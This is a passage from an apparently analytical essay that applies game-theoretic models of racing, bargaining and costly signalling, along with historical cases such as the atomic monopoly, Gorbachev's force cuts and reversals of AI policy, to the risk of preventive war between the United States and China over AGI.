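In a simplified version with invented numbers, the country that builds AGI first gets 10 and the other gets 4. If only one country races, it always comes first. Otherwise each has an even chance. If either country races, the AGI is more dangerous and both lose the same amount, whoever builds it. The table gives A's payoffs when this loss is small and when it is large.

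| What the countries do | A's payoff if rushed AGI costs each country 2 | A's payoff if rushed AGI costs each country 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both are careful | 7 | 7 |
| Only A races | 8 | 5 |
| Only B races | 2 | −1 |
| Both race | 5 | 2 |

With a loss of 2, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both race and get 5 each, although they would get 7 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a loss of 5, each side races only if it expects the other to race, which is Rousseau's stag hunt again. The game changes from the first kind to the second when the loss passes 3, which is half the difference between the first and second prizes.

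Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states competing for superintelligence face the second kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept two assumptions behind calls for a race: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and want above all to survive. But they argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. A rival that saw its survival at stake might attack the project. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever controlled it could overturn the political order at home. These risks, they argue, make winning alone worse than mutual restraint.

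In a trust dilemma, reassurance can work. With the payoffs in the right-hand column, A should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that B will be careful too. With those in the middle column, A should not be careful however confident it is that B will be. Katzke and Futerman therefore recommend that states agree not to pursue superintelligence and verify that none does.

The two models disagree because they assume different payoffs, and which payoffs are right can't be settled mathematically. A government that thinks it could control a rushed AGI will believe it faces the payoffs in the middle column, while one that expects a disaster will believe it faces those in the right-hand column. If A thinks it could control a rushed AGI and B expects a disaster, A will race, and B will race too because it expects A to. Even if both governments fear a disaster at first, a later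 government in A may fear it less, and this type shift would end the cooperation.

Other results follow just as directly from the assumptions. Abraham and colleagues assume that someone will develop AGI, so the countries in their model can agree to be careful but not to leave it unbuilt. The country that comes second always receives a positive payoff, which rules out conquest by the winner, and neither country can choose to attack. The model helps to explain why two countries might cut corners on safety, but it cannot show whether the loser would start a preventive war.

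RAND's other study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), includes hostile action from the start. Root sets up the first version as a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but each has reason to sabotage its rival whatever the rival does, so mutual sabotage follows from the payoffs. He then adds AI-derived "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse.

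The finding on repetition is surprising because players who meet again can usually punish cheating, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Fearon illustrated one reason this may fail with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight. If one is shot in the back, he can't retaliate in a second round. Repetition might likewise do little to protect B from a betrayal that gave A a decisive strategic advantage.

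Root found possible conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI once he added cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control. Raising the loss from 2 to 5 in the table has a similar effect. The two RAND studies, along with Katzke and Futerman, so support the conclusion that shared danger can make restraint attractive, provided that both governments believe in the danger and think it is large compared with the advantage of winning.

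### How likely is preventive war over AI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Their framework, as presented in the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, is based on how large a shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would prevent it, and what losses the attack would bring. These factors resemble the terms of the bargaining condition, but they also usefully account for the possibility that an attack may fail to stop the shift. If A could rebuild its data centres within a year, B would suffer the losses of a war and still lose power relative to A.

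Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power enough to justify preventive war between nuclear states. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to remove a rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously, without ever having tested the operation. The defender could add decoys, further isolate its command systems from outside networks, or hide smuggled bombs near the attacker's cities, where even a perfect missile shield would not stop them.

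North Korea's economy is tiny beside that of the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would give a state little extra ability to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, Δ stays small for the stakes that B cares about most. A nuclear war to prevent the shift would also be far too costly for B. In the worked example, once c exceeds 0.4, B would rather take everything for one year and nothing afterwards than fight, however large the coming shift.

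IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that even an elaborate attempt to disable a nuclear arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads working. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that a state could defeat nuclear retaliation, because otherwise there would be no decisive advantage to race for. Fearon's case is persuasive for systems that people can now describe, but weaker for superintelligence, whose abilities nobody can list in advance. He also accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, such as the disputed strip of border between A and B. B might then lose the strip without a war if it valued the land less than avoiding the fighting.

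Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give political reasons for doubt in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres could start a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller adds that China's leaders might be content to let American companies lead and then copy what works. A state that expects to catch up quickly has less reason to fight over falling behind.

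Leaders' disbelief that AI will become very powerful is the least durable of these protections. The White House has already put "super intelligence" in the name of its talks with China, and Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, observed that Burdette and Demelash's work implies an awkward choice for advisers, because explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. The danger of fighting a nuclear power would remain even if every leader were convinced.

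The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's 1995 argument to AI and finds a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman describe how such a war might begin. A state could launch a cyberattack or a conventional strike, hoping to keep it limited and preferring the risk of escalation to permanent defeat. Rendall and colleagues also think states might risk nuclear war to deny a rival a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be more dangerous in a race for such an advantage.

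None of these works gives a tested probability, and no state has yet faced such a choice over AI. But Burdette and Demelash conclude that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The bargaining condition suggests that this is because a stronger state has more to gain from fighting while its lead lasts. Once A's chance of winning has risen to 0.8, A will fight to avoid a yearly fall in that chance of more than about 0.033, half of B's original threshold. The threat of nuclear retaliation would still deter A if B had the means to carry it out. Otherwise, B could rely on A's promise least in the year before B caught up.

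## Signalling models when a rival's aims can change

In the bargaining models, B knows what A wants but still can't rely on A's promise. In signalling models, B does not know what A wants, and A tries to signal what it wants. A's type is the characteristic that B cannot observe. A restrained A would leave B alone even if it could dominate B, and an aggressive A would not.

Both types would claim to be restrained, so B learns little from the claim. It learns something only from an action that a restrained A is more likely to take than an aggressive A is. Game theorists call an equilibrium separating if the two types act differently, which lets B tell them apart, and pooling if they act alike, which leaves B knowing no more about A than before.

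### How two restrained states can find each other

Andrew Kydd developed the standard theory of reassurance in articles from 1997 and 2000 and a book from 2005. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, restate the book's model with simple payoffs. Two states play two rounds. In each round, both decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second.

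| What happens in a round | Payoff to a restrained state | Payoff to an aggressive state |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 |

A restrained state has the preferences of a hunter in Rousseau's stag hunt, while an aggressive state has those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Being cheated harms both types equally, but only the aggressive state forgoes a gain by not cheating. The restrained state is therefore more willing to risk cooperating. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, made this the general condition for reassurance. Trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will.

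Suppose each state thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other is restrained. In a single round, a restrained state would cooperate only if that chance were at least 50%, so neither state would cooperate. Now suppose there are two rounds, and the first matters half as much as the second. If restrained states open by cooperating and aggressive ones by defecting, a restrained state's expected payoff over both rounds is 0.2 if it cooperates first and 0.1 if it defects. An aggressive state's is 0.2 if it defects first and 0.1 if it pretends to be restrained. Neither type gains by imitating the other, so two restrained states that see each other cooperate in the first round can cooperate again when more is at stake.

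The first step must be neither too small nor too large. If the first round counted only a tenth as much as the second, an aggressive state would give up the small prize for a chance at the large one. If it counted as much as the second, a restrained state would not risk cooperating. With these payoffs and a level of trust t below 50%, the types separate when the weight of the first round lies between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). At 20% trust that means between 0.4 and about 0.67, and at 5% trust between 0.10 and 0.11. The range narrows as trust falls but never closes, which is why Kydd could conclude that restrained states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Kydd (2000) also showed in *Overcoming Mistrust* that small opening gestures can build trust among many players.

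All this depends on a state's type staying the same from one round to the next. Suppose A cooperates in the first round and B rightly infers that A is restrained, but A may turn aggressive before the second. With these payoffs, B should cooperate again if the chance that A is still restrained is at least 50%, so B can tolerate a large risk of change. If B lost 19 instead of 1 when cheated in the second round, it would need to be 95% sure that A was still restrained, even though the first-round signal was just as accurate.

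### Four ways to pay for a signal

In Kydd's game the signal is cooperation itself, and an aggressive state must forgo a gain to send it. A state can also deliberately take on a cost to be believed. In 1997 Fearon divided such signals into sunk costs, which the state bears at once and cannot recover, and tying hands, in which it arranges to suffer a loss only if it breaks its promise. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ both in when the state bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does later, so two other combinations are possible.

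| When A pays | A pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what A does later |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Later | Installment cost | Tying hands |

Quek's example of an installment cost is the upkeep of an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, but guarding and staffing it require continued spending. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost because, if the government that builds them goes to war, the lives they save offset some of the expense.

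These examples concern threats. For reassurance, A has to recover its outlay by keeping the peace instead. A might scrap a working data centre (a sunk cost), commit to funding B's safety laboratories for ten years (an installment cost), leave a deposit with a third country that returns it if A behaves (a reducible cost), or sign a treaty whose breach would bring trade sanctions (tying hands).

Tying hands looks like the best way to signal, since an honest state never suffers the penalty, but Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that it is much easier to arrange for threats than for reassurance. Voters may punish a leader who threatens a rival and then backs down, because the leader looks weak. They have less reason to punish one who breaks a promise to that rival and gains by it. A leader could publicly embrace pacifism, as Kydd suggested, but that would also restrict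 the state in dealing with third countries that might be dangerous. Allies might punish a broken promise, provided that the state needs them, they can manage without it, and they dislike what it did.

Most of the signals that scholars recommend for reassurance, such as cutting forces or forgoing easy expansion, leave even an honest state more exposed. Honest states therefore send weaker signals than they otherwise would, which are easier for a dishonest state to copy.

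### A promise not to use a decisive lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply these four kinds of signal to AI. They ask how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if powerful AI allowed it to. Their model has two states, also called A and B. It adapts Fearon's work on signalling, in which states want to show that they would fight, to a case where A wants to show restraint.

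The game has three steps. In the first, chance makes A restrained with probability π and aggressive otherwise. A knows the result, but B knows only π. A then chooses a signal of size m. In the second step, B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would end the game. If B waits, A gains a decisive strategic advantage in the third step and decides whether to exploit it.

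With tied hands, m is a penalty that A pays only if it exploits its lead. The payoffs are:

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −c | −c |
| B waits and an aggressive A exploits its lead | V_D − m | −V_B |
| B waits and a restrained A exploits its lead | −m | −V_B |
| B waits and A leaves its lead unused | 0 | 0 |

Here c is the loss each side suffers from war, V_D is what an aggressive A gains from domination, and V_B is what B loses by being dominated. B would rather fight than be dominated, so V_B is larger than c. For illustration, suppose c is 20, V_D is 50 and V_B is 100.

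If the penalty is at least 50, an aggressive A gains nothing by exploiting its lead. Both types of A accept the penalty, neither exploits, and B has no reason to attack. Patell and Guest show that this peaceful outcome exists exactly when m is at least V_D. B is safe without learning anything about A, since both types send the same signal.

If the penalty is only 30, an aggressive A accepts it, waits until it has a lead, exploits that lead and still gains 20 overall. If it refused the penalty and B attacked, it would lose 20. Since an aggressive A accepts the penalty too, B can't tell it from a restrained one.

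Sunk costs are less effective. An aggressive A would accept a sunk cost of up to 70 to appear restrained, because it would avoid a war that costs it 20 and gain a prize worth 50. A restrained A does not value the prize, so it would accept at most 20. Any sunk cost high enough to deter an aggressive A from sending the signal would therefore also deter a restrained A. The same is true of installment costs, which A also bears whatever it does with its lead. In general, an aggressive state will copy any signal whose cost does not depend on its later conduct, so long as a restrained state would find that signal worth sending.

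Reducible costs work in the model much as tied hands do. A puts up a stake and gets it back if it leaves its lead unused, so a stake of at least 50 restrains both types. Patell and Guest see it as an advantage that this doesn't depend on voters caring about a promise to a foreign rival, or on other states still being strong enough to punish A. But A must provide the stake in advance, and in the model it also loses the stake if B attacks anyway.

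An aggressive state in Kydd's game can reveal itself by refusing to cooperate, because cooperating means passing up a chance to exploit the other side now. In Patell and Guest's AI game, A has no such chance until its lead arrives, so an aggressive A gives up nothing extra by pretending to be restrained, and its behaviour before then doesn't reveal its aims. It also has more to gain from B's trust than a restrained A does. The untrustworthy state is therefore more eager to cooperate than the trustworthy one, the reverse of Kydd's condition. Yoder describes the same pattern among rising states generally: while they are weak they have to cooperate whatever their aims, and the hostile ones have good reason to wait.

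Patell and Guest found one exception. An aggressive A may fear that if it doesn't use its lead, B might catch up and become dangerous. If that fear outweighs the cost of war for A, and the penalty is at least V_D + c (70 in the example), an aggressive A would rather fight now than accept the penalty. Only a restrained A accepts it, so B can tell the two types apart. The exception holds for tied hands and reducible costs but not for the other two kinds. It doesn't prevent war if A is aggressive, because A's refusal would reveal its aggression and B would attack.

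### The chance of a turn to aggression

In the models so far, A keeps its initial type. Patell and Guest relax this assumption by allowing a type shift, in which a restrained A turns aggressive with probability p after sending its signal but before gaining its lead.

Take a B that the signal has fully convinced. If B waits, it loses V_B with probability p, an average loss of p × V_B. If it attacks, it loses c for certain. B therefore stays at peace only if

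p ≤ c/V_B

If B would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it will tolerate up to a 20% chance that its rival's aims will change. The limit is higher if war would be worse, as between nuclear powers, and lower if domination would be worse.

The condition determines how likely A must be to turn aggressive before B attacks. In the earlier example, a sincere A had a 3% chance each year of turning aggressive. At that rate, B waits if A's lead is seven years away, when p is about 19%, but attacks if it is eight years away, when p is about 22%.

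However, the condition is too generous to A. When both types send the same signal, B has no grounds for being surer of A afterwards, and the chance that A was restrained in the first place is still π. The following extension is an illustration and does not appear in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Suppose that an aggressive A stays aggressive and that nothing else holds it back. A is then restrained when its lead arrives only if it began restrained and did not change, which has probability π(1 − p). The risk to B is

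1 − π(1 − p)

and B waits if this is at most c/V_B. Let π be 0.9 and c/V_B be 0.2, as before. If p is 0.10, the risk is 0.19 and peace holds. If p is 0.15, the risk is 0.235 and B attacks. The tipping point is a p of about 0.11, little more than half of what a fully convinced B would accept. At 3% a year, B can now wait for three years instead of seven. If π were below 0.8, B would attack even if A could never change.

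B can tolerate only a small combined risk that A is deceiving it now or will change later, so if a spy proved that A was sincere, B could tolerate a higher probability p that A's aims will change.

B's decision also depends on other things it does not know. Patell and Guest stress that adversaries may doubt whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage and whether the United States would be the one to get it. If B puts the chance that A ever gains such an advantage at one half, the risk of 0.235 falls to about 0.12 and B waits. B might also expect to catch up later, so that A would have to stay restrained for only a few years. An attack might also fail, although the model assumes it would succeed. If it had only an even chance of stopping A, B would accept a risk of up to 0.4 before attacking.

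Types can also change for the better. Suppose an aggressive A has an even chance of becoming restrained before its lead arrives. With π at 0.9 and p at 0.15, the risk is 0.135 from a restrained A that becomes aggressive and 0.05 from an aggressive A that stays aggressive. The total is 0.185, so B waits. Rosato's point that nobody can know future intentions also applies to changes for the better, but realists seldom count that possibility in favour of trust.

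B's own conduct may affect which way A changes. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) presents a formal model in which one state's preferences respond to how the other treats it. This gives a restrained state an extra reason to start cooperating, and even to continue for a time after an unfriendly reply, because doing so may make the other state friendlier. The model also adds new ways for two restrained states to end up in conflict. As with racing, B's suspicion could itself make A more dangerous. In the illustration above, a rise in p from 0.10 to 0.15 would be enough to turn peace into war.

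### Penalties that would also bind a changed government

Patell and Guest's own tying-hands model further qualifies the type-shift condition. The peaceful outcome with tied hands exists only when the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination, and a penalty that large restrains the aggressive type too. Patell and Guest present the type shift as something that can break this outcome, but if a restrained A becomes exactly the model's aggressive A, it still leaves its lead unused, because using it would bring a gain of 50 and a penalty of at least 50. B's safety then doesn't depend on p or π.

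A type shift therefore matters only if it also lifts the gain above the penalty. Suppose A's new leaders value domination at 80. If the penalty is 60, they will exploit the lead for a net gain of 20, but a penalty of 100 would deter them. B needs to estimate the chance that A's future government will value domination more than it fears the penalty. Suppose B attacks if it thinks that chance is above 20%. If it puts the chance at 25% with a penalty of 60 and 5% with a penalty of 100, it attacks under the smaller penalty and waits under the larger one. B is still guessing about future intentions, but it only has to fear a change of government extreme enough to make domination worth the penalty.

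A large enough penalty would also deal with the border dispute, where A's aims stay the same. It is much less certain that anyone can create such a penalty. An aggressive government might value domination more than anything outsiders could make it lose. Patell and Guest point out that a sum that seems vast today could look trivial after an AI-driven economic boom, and that a state with a decisive lead might no longer care what other states think of it. They believe damage to its reputation would still matter somewhat, because a state might prefer outgrowing its rivals to ruling them as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough.

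The penalty may also shrink when the government changes. If A's courts and voters are supposed to impose it, leaders who turn aggressive may first weaken the courts. In 1997 Fearon gave a related reason to doubt that leaders can tie their hands for long, and Yoder applies it to reassurance. In a crisis, the leader who makes a commitment will also suffer for breaking it. Over decades, "leaders and circumstances change", and a successor may feel little embarrassment at breaking a predecessor's commitment. A deposit held abroad does not depend on embarrassment, but if A had overwhelming force, it might take the deposit back.

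The objection holds for sunk costs, installment costs and good behaviour by a state still too weak to behave badly, none of which is good evidence about a distant future. At best they reveal what A's present government is like, and they may not reveal even that when a decisive lead is in prospect. The objection fails against a penalty or forfeitable stake that exceeds what any likely government would gain and that A cannot escape once it is strong. It also fails against a measure that removes the option of domination, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, because B would then be safe whatever A wanted. Smaller penalties would restrain some future governments but not others, so B could count them as reducing its risk without relying on them alone.

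### Signals sent more than once

If evidence about A becomes outdated, A can supply new evidence. Patell and Guest think continuing diplomacy can help with type shifts this way, because it "refreshes reassurances" and gives B some sign of whether A's aims are changing. The sessions of the AI Dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on would be an example, though a weak one, because talking requires almost no sacrifice.

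At a 3% yearly chance of change, if A proved today that it was restrained, it would still have about a 26% chance of turning aggressive within ten years. If A could prove its restraint again every year until its lead arrived, B would face only the risk of a change since the latest proof, about 3%. This reduction in risk depends largely on whether A can really prove its restraint each time.

In the earlier case, B's estimate of the risk had risen to 0.235 and B was about to attack. If A first takes a further step that a restrained A would always take and an aggressive A would take only half the time, Bayes' rule lowers B's estimate to about 0.13, and B waits. But if an aggressive A would also always take the step, B's estimate stays at 0.235, however many such steps A takes.

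Kydd's game suggests that a useful step must make an aggressive A give up something it wants now, such as a chance to seize the disputed border while B is distracted. But a decisive lead raises the stakes of the final round. An aggressive state would make concessions it would once have refused if they gave it a chance at domination, so the concessions would have to grow as the lead came nearer. B must also still be able to respond if A refuses, so the test has to come before A gains its lead.

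Installment costs have a modest use here. Quek distinguishes between payments that a state cannot escape and payments that it could stop making, and notes that the second kind creates its own commitment problem. But A's ability to stop is useful to B, because if A's new leaders cancelled the funding for B's laboratories, B would learn that something had changed, perhaps years before it mattered. Patient leaders whose aims had changed would keep paying, however, so continued payment proves little, and a cancellation might be only a budget cut.

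B could also make pretence less rewarding. In Patell and Guest's model, B can only attack or wait, but *Hedging for Better Bets*, by Yoder, examines a third choice, limited containment short of war. A rising state that meets some opposition however well it behaves gains less by feigning good intentions, so its conduct becomes more informative. Yoder's later article mentions an alternative in which the declining state withdraws from a region to see how the rising state behaves unopposed.

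Containment can also protect B against a change that no signal could reveal. Suppose B spends 3 units on hardening its networks and dispersing its forces, which cuts its loss from domination from 100 to 60. At the same 0.235 risk of betrayal that led to war before, B loses 20 if it attacks and an average of 23.5 if it waits without these defences. If it waits with them, its average loss is about 17, including the 3 units spent. B would therefore choose the defences, even though the risk of betrayal is unchanged.

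## Historical evidence on changed intentions and feared shifts in power

B must make its own estimate of the most important number in the models, the chance that a restrained rival turns aggressive before B can respond. The earlier example assumed 3% a year. Historical cases provide a rough check on that figure and some evidence on whether states that fear a rival's rise attack as readily as the bargaining condition implies.

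### Five pairs of great powers

In his 2021 book *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato tested his theory on five relationships that other scholars regard as good examples of trust between great powers. He concluded that the governments in all five remained acutely uncertain about each other. The later history of each pair gives some idea of how long good relations last.

| Pair | Period in Rosato's book | What came later |
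|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 1871–90 | War in 1914, after 24 years |
| Britain and the United States | 1895–1906 | No war in the 120 years since |
| France and Germany | 1919–30 | War in 1939, after 9 years |
| Japan and the United States | 1919–30 | War in 1941, after 11 years |
| The Soviet Union and the United States | 1985–90 | No war in the 36 years since, counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor |

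If one counts each pair's years only until it goes to war, the table covers 200 years and three wars, a rate of 1.5% a year. Without Britain and the United States, it covers 80 years and the same three wars, or almost 4% a year. Over 20 years, the lower rate gives about a 26% chance of war and the higher rate about 53%.

These are crude figures from five hand-picked cases, and some of the periods end where they do because relations were about to get worse. War is also a poor measure of intentions. Germany's aims changed when Hitler took power in 1933, six years before the war with France, and Russia and the United States have been hostile for much of the time since 1990 without fighting each other, so the rates probably understate how often intentions change. Still, they suggest that the earlier 3% was not absurd, and that B would gain a great deal by working out whether A is more like Britain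 or Germany, which Rosato thinks it can't do with any confidence.

### Why Britain stopped competing with the United States

In 1895 a quarrel over Venezuela's border led to talk of war between Britain and the United States. Over the next decade Britain accepted arbitration of the border, agreed that the United States could build and control a canal across Central America, and withdrew most of its warships from the Caribbean. Owen uses this period as evidence that liberal states tend to trust each other. In his view, people in each country came to see the other as a fellow democracy and stopped expecting it to attack.

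Rosato argues that Britain gave up competing with the United States because it was short of resources, not because it trusted the Americans. As Irfan summarises the argument, Britain could not be strong everywhere at once and had more pressing adversaries than the distant United States.

Those who see trust in these cases consider it enough that a state stopped guarding against a rival and that its leaders spoke of that rival as a friend. Rosato also asks why the state stopped. If it had a material motive, or its leaders still had doubts, he takes this as a sign that trust was missing. Few cases could pass his test, since governments nearly always have some doubts and a limited budget.

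The shortage of resources also doesn't fully explain why Britain chose to save money on the American side. That would have been reckless if the United States had seemed as likely to attack as Germany. Distance explains only part of the choice, because Canada, then part of the British Empire, shared thousands of miles of border with the United States. British leaders seem to have judged American intentions less dangerous than German ones. B could similarly judge A less dangerous than another rival without being certain of A's intentions.

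### Gorbachev's force cuts

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations in December 1988 that he would cut his armed forces by half a million troops. The cuts included 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, where they had threatened Western Europe most directly. Kydd counts these cuts, along with Gorbachev's other concessions, as costly signals that reassured the West, because a Soviet Union bent on expansion would have been unlikely to make them. Evan Montgomery, writing in 2006, also thought such reassurance was possible, but stressed that a state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to achieve it.

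Mearsheimer's interviewers put a version of this argument to him in *Conversations in International Relations* (2006). They pointed out that Gorbachev had cut the forces most useful for a surprise attack and had tried to take ideology out of the two sides' rivalry in the Third World. Western governments suspected a trick for some time, they said, but found this harder and harder to believe. Mearsheimer replied that Gorbachev had never managed to signal benign intentions. He argued that mostly capabilities had changed, because the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe had collapsed, followed by the Soviet Union itself.

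The order of events is some evidence against Mearsheimer's view. Ronald Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, said in Moscow in May 1988 that he had been talking about another era. The Berlin Wall fell 18 months later, and the Soviet Union lasted until December 1991. But Soviet economic troubles were already obvious in 1988, so a Western leader might have relaxed because Soviet intentions had changed or because Soviet power was declining. The Soviet military cuts fit both explanations, because withdrawing a tank division suggests that an attack is less likely to be planned and also makes one less likely to succeed.

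In August 1991, less than three years after the speech, hard-line Soviet officials detained Gorbachev and tried to take power. The coup failed within days. If it had succeeded, everything Western governments had learned about Gorbachev's sincerity would have been out of date, but the new leaders would have inherited an army that had already left Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Whatever the cuts had revealed about Gorbachev, they could reassure the West about the future mainly because they were hard to undo.

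Irfan doubts how much we can learn from the Soviet case about rivalry between great powers, because the Soviet Union could no longer afford to compete. The same doubt applies to AI, since the United States and China can both afford a long race. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to push either into concessions as large as Gorbachev's.

### What changes when a new leader takes over

In *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015) used votes in the United Nations General Assembly to study how often a change of leader alters foreign policy, which a handful of famous cases cannot show. They compared how a country's votes changed when a new leader drew support from the same groups in society as the previous leader and when the new leader drew on different groups. For example, a conservative who replaces another conservative may keep the same backers, while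 a socialist who replaces a conservative probably won't. Votes changed more when the new leader had different backers, and this effect was stronger in autocracies than in democracies.

*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the argument from UN votes to alliances, trade and economic sanctions. The study covers leadership transitions around the world from 1918 to 2018, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. It again finds that democracies have more consistent foreign policies, although Alexis de Tocqueville had feared that their frequent changes of leader would make them less consistent. Leeds and Mattes argue that leaders need broad support to win elections, which discourages sharp changes in policy. A new leader who wants such a change may also need the legislature's consent.

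If this is right, a promise from a democratic A should outlast its leader more often than a promise from an autocratic A. B could also watch for a warning sign, a new leader who depends on different supporters from the last one. It may hardly matter to B whether A's present leader stays or an heir from the same faction takes over.

But votes in the General Assembly are a weak guide to what B most wants to know. Most resolutions bind nobody, so a government can vote for peace while planning a war. Iraq and Kuwait usually voted alike, as Arab states tend to, so their votes gave no hint that Iraq would invade in 1990. A government may also change its vote to please an aid donor without changing its aims. No resolution has ever tested what a state would do if it could dominate all its rivals. An average also reveals little about rare, extreme changes, which are what worry a B that fears a decisive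 strategic advantage.

Studies of turnover also miss leaders who change their minds while in office. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev was helping Mao Zedong's China build nuclear plants and had promised it a sample atomic bomb. The arrangement began to break down in June 1959, as Burr and Richelson (2000) recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. Both leaders were still in power when Soviet help ended, and China had received neither the bomb nor any of the key components for its plutonium complex.

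### How long AI policies have lasted

AI policy has existed for only a few years, but governments and companies have already reversed some of their main commitments.

| Policy or pledge | Adopted | Reversed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---:|
| US executive order on safe AI | October 2023 | January 2025 | almost 15 months |
| US rule capping AI chip exports to most countries | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |
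| US licence requirement that halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April 2025 | July 2025 | 3 months |
| Anthropic's unilateral commitments to pause | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 months |

The executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Biden also issued the wider chip rule, in his last week as president. Trump's officials announced they were ending it two days before companies would have had to comply.

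American policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly under a single president. Trump's government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would let them resume. In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Eleven months later, three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department was tightening the rules again. A Chinese official planning around these rules would have had to revise the plan about every six months.

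Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause its work if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It later withdrew this unilateral commitment because it saw little point in pausing alone while competitors continued. The same leaders were still in charge and said they still feared the same dangers. This case is closer to the commitment problem than to a change of aims, because the company now stood to lose more by keeping its promise.

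All four reversals came within the five years that B waited in the opening example. The table lists only commitments that someone dropped, so this is less alarming than it looks. The American controls on chip sales to China that Biden introduced in October 2022 have broadly survived under both parties, although their details keep changing. None of the four commitments was a promise to a rival. Trump could revoke Biden's order without offending a foreign government or giving up anything of value, but a promise not to attack China might be harder to abandon. All four examples are American, partly because American officials argue over their rules in public. Outsiders would find it harder to tell when China's leaders had changed their minds.

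Leeds and Mattes find democracies more consistent, which they attribute to procedures that slow changes in policy. Those procedures hardly apply to executive orders, which a president can revoke with a signature, or to export rules, which officials can rewrite without a vote in Congress. This may help explain why the United States has changed course so often despite being a democracy. An American promise about AI would therefore give B better evidence about the future if Congress had passed it into law.

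### The American monopoly on the atomic bomb

Only the United States had atomic weapons between its first test in July 1945 and the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how much American policy in those years depended on guesses about when other countries would catch up. The United States knew it would lose its great advantage, and Burdette and Demelash think a state in that position is more likely to start a preventive war than one that fears a rival's monopoly.

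The philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill both argued for such a war, according to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the US Defense Department. Gentile, a military historian, found that the idea became widespread and influenced American planning after 1945, although leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* treats this moral aversion to starting a war as probably the main reason the United States did not attack. It also credits the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin would take fewer risks than Hitler had, which was a judgement about future intentions. The United States also faced practical obstacles. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe. American intelligence also thought there was time, which gave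 the government little reason to fight in 1948 to keep its lead. In July of that year, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, about four years later than the Soviets actually got one.

The restraint of those years supports the case for reassurance only if it came from something lasting in the American government. Fifteen years later, a different president considered an attack much more seriously, this time on China.

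### Whether to bomb China's nuclear plants

John F. Kennedy thought that a Chinese bomb might be the worst event of the 1960s. His arms control director, William Foster, remembered him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese plants. Burr and Richelson show that Kennedy's officials funded a huge intelligence effort, tried repeatedly to interest the Soviet Union in joint action, and discussed sabotage with the son of Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek.

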